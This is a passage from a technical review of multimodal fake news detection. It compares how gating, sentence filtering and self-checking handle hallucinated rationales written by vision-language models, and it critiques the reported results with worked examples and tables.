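| Qwen2-VL alone | 0.8709 | 0.7363 | 0.5548 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9177 | 0.8842 | 0.7920 |
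| FSRU | 0.9315 | 0.9871 | 0.7639 |
| ARG, rerun | 0.8703 | 0.9077 | 0.7957 |
| MMRGV without the gating module | 0.9483 | 0.9936 | 0.7891 |
| Full MMRGV | 0.9662 | 0.9972 | 0.8060 |

On Weibo, the rerun of ARG scored almost five points below RoBERTa and almost the same as Qwen2-VL alone. Like Qwen2-VL, it rarely flagged real posts but missed many fake ones. These results would make sense if ARG mostly followed Qwen2-VL's verdicts, even though it was trained to predict when they are wrong. But on the other two datasets, where Qwen2-VL did much worse than RoBERTa, ARG scored slightly higher than RoBERTa. The rerun might also have been poorly tuned, and Chen and colleagues warn that its results may differ from the original paper's.

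Removing MMRGV's gating module lowered macro-F1 from 0.9662 to 0.9483 on Weibo and from 0.8060 to 0.7891 on GossipCop. Without the module, the model misclassified about 28 more of the 1,571 test posts on Weibo and 36 more of the 2,466 on GossipCop, where its score fell below RoBERTa's. However, this test removed the correctness label, the gate, and the attention between rationale and content together, so the label's contribution can't be isolated from the result.

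Most of the benefit on Weibo and GossipCop seems to come from rationales about text. Removing the text rationale lowered scores by 1.4 points on Weibo and 1.3 on GossipCop, while removing the image rationale lowered them by 0.8 points on Weibo and had no effect on GossipCop. Twitter was the only dataset where the image rationale mattered most, and there the detector CSFND reached 0.9979 without any rationales. The experiments therefore don't provide much evidence about hallucinated descriptions of images.

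The high scores may also depend on how the researchers divided the data. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and tested on later news than they trained on, to avoid inflated results. Chen and colleagues describe a split that keeps the share of fake posts equal in each part, but they don't mention dates. If posts about the same event are in both the training and test sets, the correctness predictor can learn which events Qwen2-VL gets wrong, which won't help it with posts about new events.

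### How many verdicts the classifier corrects

Chen and colleagues also counted how often MMRGV changed Qwen2-VL's verdicts on Weibo. It corrected more than 90% of the wrong verdicts, including 95.3% for the image rationales, and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. They take this as evidence that MMRGV is robust to hallucination.

A classifier that never reads a rationale would also "correct" most wrong verdicts, just by being right about the post. RoBERTa is 91.8% accurate on Weibo. If its errors had nothing to do with Qwen2-VL's, it would be right on 91.8% of the posts that Qwen2-VL got wrong. The table applies these rates to the roughly 203 wrong and 1,368 right verdicts that Qwen2-VL's own accuracy implies:

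| Classifier | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts turned into errors |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, assuming independent errors | 92%, or 186 | 8%, or 112 |
| MMRGV, using its approximate rates | 90%, or 183 | 2%, or 27 |

By this estimate, MMRGV is no better than RoBERTa at correcting wrong verdicts, but it makes far fewer mistakes when the verdict is right. If so, its success comes from good rationales, and there is little sign that it offers special protection against bad ones.

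The independence assumption probably favors RoBERTa too much, because posts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If RoBERTa corrected only 75% of the wrong verdicts, 90% would be a clear improvement. Confirming this would require RoBERTa's actual rate or, better, the rate for MMRGV trained without rationales, but the paper gives neither.

The high rate for image rationales may be misleading, because Qwen2-VL often can't determine from an image alone whether a story is true. If undetermined verdicts count as wrong here, as they do in training, many of the "corrections" are posts on which the model gave no answer.

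### Right verdicts with invented details

For the earlier photo of football fans with the false caption "protesters in Paris", one rationale concludes that the post is fake because of a stock agency's watermark that isn't in the photo. Another accurately describes the fans and their shirts but gives no verdict because the image doesn't show where they are. The first rationale gets a 1 and the second gets a 0.

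MMRGV's first training stage could even reinforce the mistake. It treats the rationale with the watermark as a correct match for the photo and makes their embeddings more similar. The accurate rationale has no such effect, so a visual description can be entirely grounded without helping the system learn to match text to images.

How often this happens depends on how closely right verdicts are linked to true descriptions, and Wang and colleagues found that the link is weak. The share of rationales labelled correct can therefore rise while the descriptions get worse.

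*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) found a related problem in text-only rationales. Advanced language models often write rationales with useless steps, or too few useful ones, even when the verdict is right. The paper's method removes one step at a time and measures how much a model's confidence in the verdict changes. Unlike a single label for the whole rationale, this shows which steps matter for the decision. But a false step can raise confidence as easily as a true one, so this measure doesn't test grounding either.

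Training the predictor on visual evidence scores would be more direct. The checker that produces them also makes mistakes, but the accurate description of the football fans would at least get a high score. The classifier could learn to predict both the score and whether the verdict is correct, since a true description is useful even when the conclusion is wrong.

### Using the verdict itself as the signal

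He and colleagues object in the FactGuard paper that nobody knows at test time whether a verdict is correct. The same is true of any label a classifier predicts, so whether this is a problem depends on how accurate the predictions are on new posts. Neither ARG nor MMRGV comes with a published accuracy for its correctness predictor, which makes this hard to judge.

FactGuard, which uses only text, has a different training target. A language model extracts the main events from an article and writes a separate rationale about whether the story fits common sense. Two branches combine these texts. Training pushes an estimate for one branch toward 0 and an estimate for the other toward the language model's verdict, which is 1 for "fake" and 0 for "real". The idea is that common sense is most useful when it finds a contradiction. The paper describes these as targets for the branch weights, but in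 its equations a separate network produces the weights, much as in ARG and MMRGV.

Its experiments include a direct test of the correctness label, because He and colleagues replaced their own module with ARG's:

| FactGuard version | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| No module for judging the rationale | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| ARG's correctness module | 0.782 | 0.775 |
| FactGuard's own module | 0.801 | 0.805 |

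ARG's module raised the score by 0.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 0.5 on the other. Averaging these changes with the gains of 0.3 and 0.8 points in ARG itself gives an effect of about a quarter of a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in test sets of 1,951 and 1,258 articles. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ARG, since its competitors ran its module inside a system designed around their own. They also report only one random seed. Still, these are the closest available tests of the label by itself, and they give little reason to expect the label to help much.

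FactGuard's signal depends on which model writes the verdicts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Weibo, Qwen2-VL was right in 92.0% of its "fake" verdicts and 82.5% of its "real" ones, which fits FactGuard's assumption. The reverse was true of DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, which was right in 79.2% of its "fake" verdicts and 92.0% of its "real" ones. A classifier that gives more weight to a "fake" verdict could therefore do worse if the model changes.

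Like ARG, FactGuard has a version that works without a language model at run time. It scored 0.788 on Weibo21 and 0.790 on GossipCop, 1.3 and 1.5 points below the full system. These scores are at least as good as those of the full ARG, which needs a rationale for every article.

### Asking another model to judge the reasoning

In the EASE system, a separate evaluator decides whether to use a language model's reasoning about a news item. To train the evaluator, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*, had ChatGPT rate whether such reasoning was reliable and explain its ratings, then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to imitate these judgments. EASE first searches the web for evidence. If the evidence is too weak, it turns to the language model's reasoning, and if the evaluator rejects that as well, it relies on emotional tone and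 style.

This signal concerns the quality of the reasoning, so a rationale with the right verdict can still be rejected. But the evaluator learns from ChatGPT's ratings, and both models may accept a fluent fabrication. The gate also keeps or discards the whole rationale, so a wrong rejection loses everything useful in the text.

*From Predictions to Analyses* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents EARAM, a system in which a small multimodal model selects useful rationales from a vision-language model's analyses. EARAM uses these rationales to make its decision, and only then helps the vision-language model write an explanation. A hallucination in that explanation can therefore mislead a reader but can't change the decision. Rationales selected this way don't necessarily help other detectors. In the DIFAR experiments, rationales from EARAM lowered the CLIP-based detector's score.

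### HybridNet's attention without a reliability label

*HybridNet* (Tah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate reliability label. The vision-language model Gemma 3 writes three comparisons for each post: its image with its text, its image with one found online, and its text with captions found online. A small transformer, the type of attention network that language models use, combines these comparisons with features from an existing detector. The transformer learns only from the true label.

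Tah and colleagues argue that attention can reduce the influence of unreliable reasoning, but they don't measure whether it does. With all the training data, HybridNet raised the accuracy of a strong detector, FraudNet, from 91.1% to 91.92%. With half the data and a much weaker CLIP-based detector, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 79.45%. Some of the larger gain probably comes from the online evidence, which could help even if the attention never learned to detect hallucinations.

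One test suggests that accurate verdicts and useful rationales may not always go together. Gemma gave a verdict after each comparison, and HybridNet then trained on 30% of the data with only one type of rationale at a time. FraudNet alone scored 88.09% with the same amount of data.

| Rationale used | Accuracy of Gemma's verdict | Accuracy of HybridNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image with text | 68.7% | 87.69% |
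| Image with online image | 73.8% | 88.24% |
| Text with online captions | 59.2% | 88.50% |
| All three | 58.2% | 90.33% |

The text comparison had the least accurate verdicts of the three but gave the best result of any single rationale. It beat the image comparison by only about 18 of 7,000 test posts, so the order could be chance. Combining all three gave a larger gain, 2.2 points over FraudNet, even though Gemma's overall verdict was right only 58.2% of the time. Labeling the rationales by whether that verdict was correct would have marked about four in ten of these useful sets as wrong.

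## Removing doubtful text before the classifier reads it

Unlike a gate, a filter can delete a false sentence before the classifier reads it, so the sentence has no effect on the decision. However, filters also delete true sentences, so the classifier loses the information in them.

### Dropping a sentence, a rationale or the decision

The smallest thing to drop is a single sentence. Let p be the probability that it is true, b the benefit of keeping a true sentence and c the harm of keeping a false one. Keeping the sentence is worthwhile if

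p · b > (1 − p) · c

If a false sentence does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the filter should keep only sentences that are more than 75% likely to be true. Nobody knows how much good or harm each sentence would do, so researchers apply one rule to all of them, although some wrong deletions do much more harm than others. In the cab example, losing the woman's red coat wouldn't matter, but losing the line of cabs would remove the evidence of sarcasm.

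A system can also drop a whole rationale, for instance when its visual evidence score is below a cutoff, and classify the post from its own text and image. If the filter drops a rationale by mistake, the classifier loses every useful sentence in it. This matters less if other rationales contain the same information. When Wan and colleagues gave the COOLANT detector only the two of DIFAR's five rationales that are about the image, its score fell by at most 0.8 points on any of the four datasets. With only the two about the text, it fell by up to 2.3 points.

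Finally, the system can refer the post to a human reviewer instead of deciding automatically. Suppose each review counts as a loss of 1 and each wrong decision as a loss of 10, and reviewers are right 95% of the time. A referral then has an expected loss of 1 for the review plus 0.5 for the reviewer's possible mistakes. An automatic decision has an expected loss of 10 · (1 − p), where p is now the probability that the classifier is right, so the system should refer every post with p below 85%.

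This rule needs accurate probabilities. In tests by Wan and colleagues, DIFAR's rationales reduced the average gap between the detectors' confidence and their accuracy by up to 47.5%. But even when the average gap is small, a false rationale can make the classifier confidently wrong about some posts. Running the classifier with and without the rationale, and referring every post where the two decisions differ, would catch some of these errors. It would catch the cab post, because the false rationale reverses the classifier's decision.

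### DIFAR's filter

DIFAR filters single sentences. GPT-4o writes a rationale for each of the five prompts, and the system splits the rationales into sentences and gives every sentence two scores. For the factuality score, it retrieves several Wikipedia documents and computes

factuality(r) = max over documents d of ½ · (stance(r, d) + summary(r, d))

One model estimates how strongly document d supports sentence r, and another estimates how well r summarizes d. The formula takes the maximum over documents, so one supportive document is enough. The relevance score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sentence and the post's text. DIFAR keeps the top half of the sentences under each score. The remaining sentences then go into the average with the post's own.

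Take the photo of football fans with the caption "protesters in Paris", and suppose the rationale has four sentences. The scores are invented:

| Sentence | Stance | Summary | Factuality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people wear matching football shirts. | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Paris has a long history of street protests. | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| A stock agency's watermark covers one corner. | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
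| The protesters carry banners. | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The filter keeps the sentences about the banners and the history of Paris because they are in the top half under both scores. It correctly deletes the mention of the invented watermark, but it also deletes the mention of the shirts, the only detail that contradicts the caption. The banners aren't in the photo either, but they stay because Wikipedia describes protests in Paris with banners. The relevance score makes this problem worse, because a sentence that repeats a false caption will usually resemble the caption more than a sentence that contradicts it does.

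Keeping a fixed share of sentences is also crude, because the filter deletes at least half of a perfect rationale and can keep half of one that is entirely false. If the two scores were unrelated, only about a quarter of the sentences would pass both cutoffs.

### How much the filter helps

Wan and colleagues tested three detectors with and without the filter. On FineFake, the micro-F1 scores were:

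| Detector | No rationales | Unfiltered rationales | Filtered rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.7 | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| CAFE | 76.2 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| COOLANT | 76.2 | 78.9 | 81.2 |

Unfiltered text lowered the CLIP-based detector's performance by 3.0 points, while filtered text raised it by 1.4. The other two detectors already benefited from the unfiltered text, and filtering roughly doubled their gains.

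FineFake is the most favorable dataset, though. The next table gives the change in score due to the filter on all four:

| Detector | Fakeddit | FakeNewsNet | FineFake | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +2.5 | +0.9 | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| CAFE | −0.3 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| COOLANT | +0.9 | +0.1 | +2.3 | +1.9 |

The average gain is 1.6 points, which is no larger than the typical variation between test folds. Wan and colleagues also ran each detector five times per fold and reported the best run, which probably inflates all the scores.

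Some of the gain may come from having less text, because every deletion gives the post's own sentences more weight in the average. This would fit the results for the CLIP-based detector, which added text hurts most and the filter helps most. Deleting the same number of sentences at random would test this explanation, but the DIFAR paper reports no such test.

Stricter filtering raised the factuality and relevance scores of the remaining text, but detection didn't keep improving. Wan and colleagues suspect that strict filtering removes useful content. The two scores also don't measure everything that makes a rationale useful. Lightly filtered DIFAR rationales scored about the same as those from the earlier method EFND, but led to clearly different detection results. The scores are still somewhat useful, because deleting the lowest-scoring quarter of EFND's sentences improved detection.

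Three misinformation experts also compared 200 pairs of rationales and chose the more helpful one in each pair. They preferred DIFAR's unfiltered rationales to EFND's and to those from a single prompt. Filtering reduced this advantage, and in some cases the experts preferred the single-prompt rationale to the filtered one. They often disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and they never compared filtered and unfiltered text directly.

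Wan and colleagues think the deletions made the text less coherent. A sentence like "This suggests a match, not a protest" makes little sense without the sentence about the shirts. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem in text-only reasoning by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. Lost connections affect a classifier less if it encodes each sentence separately, so a system could give it the filtered text and show reviewers the full rationale with the deletions marked.

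### Checking objects against the image

A filter for hallucinations has to use the image. Wikipedia contains evidence that protests take place in Paris, but not that a particular photo shows one.

Ren and colleagues do this for objects with a method called SSAV, which edits a description after the vision-language model has finished it. A program finds the object words and sends four versions of each to a separate object detector, such as "dog", "a photo of dog", "an image containing dog" and "dog in the scene". The detector returns boxes around possible matches, each with a score. If there really is a dog, all four queries should give high scores and boxes around the same animal. SSAV computes

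semantic score = average of the best score for each query

spatial score = share of queries that agree · overlap of their boxes · lead over the runner-up

final score = √(semantic score · spatial score)

The lead is 0.5 if the best and second-best boxes tie, and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. If the final score is too low, SSAV deletes the object's phrase or replaces it with neutral wording. For the rationale about the cab photo, the values might be:

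| Object | Semantic score | Queries that agree | Overlap | Lead | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.6 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| dog | 0.2 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| cabs | 0.6 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

With a cutoff of 0.4, SSAV would delete the invented dog but also the real cabs. Because the street is full of cabs, different queries can lead to different ones, which lowers the spatial score. Ren and colleagues list repeated, small and partly hidden objects as weaknesses of the method. The false claim that the street is "almost empty" would stay because it doesn't name an absent object.

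On 500 photos, SSAV lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random lowered it to 43.4%, so more than a third of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. DIFAR's results don't include such a comparison.

The edits also removed many real objects. SSAV rejected 464 objects, but only 373 of the 1,531 that the researchers could clearly label were invented. About 164 captions still contained an invented object afterward, so SSAV caught at most about 209 of the 373. Therefore, roughly half or more of the objects it removed were probably real.

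On POPE's yes-or-no questions, SSAV raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.9% to 83.1% on the adversarial set but lowered it from 90.3% to 88.5% on the random set. Checking can therefore lower accuracy overall when the model already makes few mistakes. These tests measure the text, not the decisions of a classifier that reads it. In their survey of fake news detection, Ai and colleagues also say that reducing hallucination at inference time, without retraining the vision-language model, is underexplored.

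### Cutoffs with a guarantee

A filter can aim for a chosen error rate instead of always deleting half of the text. Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, do this while the model is writing. They add random noise to one copy of the image, subtract the same noise from another, and measure how each copy changes a word's score. Combining the two changes gives each word a value. Words that depend on the image tend to get clearly positive values, while values for ungrounded words should scatter evenly around zero. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many ungrounded words are among the strongly positive ones. If 20 words are above +1 and 2 are below −1, about 10% of those 20 are probably ungrounded. The even scatter is only an assumption, and a photo with few objects gives too few values for a reliable estimate.

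Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) filter text after the model has generated it in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*. They split a description into claims, use CLIP to score each claim against the image, and delete those below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they take 400 images with labelled claims and find, for each image, the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. To get error-free text for 90% of new images, they sort the 400 cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the 361st, because 0.9 · 401 rounds up to 361. The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the 400, which is doubtful for breaking news. The 90% is also an average over all images, so the share with error-free text can be lower among hard images.

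A filter can satisfy this guarantee by deleting nearly everything, because an empty description counts as error-free. Filtering cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an error from 87.8% to about 10%. The filter caught 95.3% of the false claims, but its F1 of 0.504 implies that only 34% of the claims it deleted were false. The paper's results for random deletion imply that about a third of all claims were false, so the deleted claims were hardly more likely to be false than the average claim, and the filter must have deleted roughly nine out of ten claims. For GPT-4o-mini, which makes fewer errors, about 95% of the deleted claims were true.

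A better checker should need fewer deletions for the same guarantee. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, have the model that wrote the text check it. They ask the model whether the image supports each claim and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This separated true from false claims better than CLIP did overall, and it removed every claim less often. The guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, at least 83% of the remaining claims are correct on average. "Correct" here means matching the labels, which GPT-5.4 produced for two of the three tasks. A human reviewer agreed with only 86% of a sample of 372 of those labels.

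### When the checker repeats the mistake

A model that checks its own text may misread the image the same way twice. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

To test whether the models were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easily each writer's errors passed. A checker's odds of accepting an error were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was its own. A checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

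Such a checker is a weak filter. Suppose a quarter of a rationale's statements are false and the checker accepts 95% of the true ones. If it accepts 30% of the false ones, about 10% of the remaining statements are false. If it accepts 71% of the false ones, about 20% of the remaining statements are false, only slightly better than the 25% without a filter.

Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help much, because the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. A narrower check by Jin and colleagues worked better. The model named one visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative, then reported on that detail in a fresh run without seeing either answer. For the cab post, the model could count the cars in one lane instead of judging whether the street is empty. The check caught 23.9% of the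 wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones.

In a comparison of five models, wrong answers passed 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn explanations of mostly everyday photos into 210 questions and answer them from the images. Three experts judged 95.0% of the answers correct. This result is encouraging, but if most of the explanations were accurate, it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o catches a false one.

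The success of self-checking in *IntroConformal* doesn't contradict these results. Self-checking was compared with CLIP, which Li and colleagues suspect struggles with long, detailed claims. Also, a model that answers yes too often can still give false claims a lower probability of yes, and a calibrated cutoff can use that difference. A strong checker that makes different mistakes from the writer would be even better. It should receive one statement at a time without the surrounding argument, because Nguyen and colleagues found that a plausible rationale can make models miss false statements.

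### Hallucinations as a clue

Some researchers object that deleting hallucinations throws away information. Ma, Ma and colleagues argue in *PHPFND* (2026) that the parts of a news article where a language model hallucinates are also the hardest for a fake news detector.

In PHPFND, GPT-4o writes about an article, and a detection module checks the generated text for conflicts with the article, with other generated sentences, and with Wikipedia or readers' comments. GPT-4o corrects its errors in up to three rounds, and the system counts how often each article sentence led to an error. The classifier then gives more attention to article sentences with high counts and less to generated sentences that are still false. For example, if two article sentences would otherwise get equal attention and a high count adds 1.5 to the attention score of one, softmax gives that sentence 82% of their combined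 weight.

Accuracy was 94.1% on Weibo21 and 92.2% on Pheme, but fell to 89.4% and 87.8% without the adjusted attention. Removing the adjustment eliminates both the extra attention to difficult sentences and the reduced attention to false ones, so it is unclear how much the clue contributes.

The articles that cause hallucinations seem harder to classify. A simple baseline misclassified 32.1% of them on Weibo21 and 35.6% on Pheme, compared with about 25% and 26% of all articles. PHPFND lowered the error rates on these articles to 18.7% and 19.2%. Its error rates over all articles were 5.9% and 7.8%, so it improved more on the other articles. Wikipedia and readers' comments may explain much of that improvement.

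NRFE, the method from *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, goes further by training on deliberately false reasoning. Llama 3 receives the correct label and writes arguments for and against it. It also rates the article's credibility from 0 to 100, and rewrites an argument until the rating moves far enough in the intended direction or the attempts run out. Because the arguments depend on the true label, they would reveal it in testing, so a second model, the student, learns to reproduce the first model's results from the article alone.

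The student was 85.7% accurate on PolitiFact, compared with 82.5% for BERT and 84.6% for the best competitor. It also led on two Twitter datasets, but those results are hard to interpret because the paper counts "false rumors" as true and "true rumors" as false. None of the reported tests removes only the wrong arguments, so the effect of including them is unknown. Arguments written to contradict a known label may also differ from the mistakes a model makes by accident.

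Both methods use only text. A version of PHPFND for images could give extra attention to the part of a photo that led to an error, such as a blurry crowd where the model described banners. Like a filter, it would still need a reliable image check to find those errors.

### Filtering compared with gating

A gate takes little computation, since it adds only a few small network layers, but it needs labelled posts for training. A filter needs no labels if someone else has trained the checker, but every check takes time. SSAV made 6,276 calls to its object detector for 500 captions, which added 16% to the running time. DIFAR has to search Wikipedia and run several models for each post. A filter can be added to almost any classifier, although the classifier should be trained on filtered text if it will receive filtered text in use.

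Gating is easier to reverse within a decision than deletion. If the gate gives a rationale a weight of 0.1, very strong evidence in it can still change the result, while a deleted sentence has no influence. However, the system can store deleted sentences and run the classifier again with a looser cutoff if a user appeals.

Filtering is easier to inspect than gating because a reviewer can compare a deleted sentence with the photo and see whether the deletion was right. A gate weight of 0.2 for a whole branch doesn't show which statement is doubtful, and in MiDRE the reviewer would have to interpret a separate gate in every layer.

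The filter and the gate can also work together. Checking a rationale against the image can remove false descriptions, but it can't show whether the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues found that rationales without any visual error are often still wrong about why a meme is harmful. A gate could then set how much weight the classifier gives the remaining argument. To test whether this helps, researchers would have to compare the filter alone, the gate alone and both together on the same posts, with random deletion as a control.
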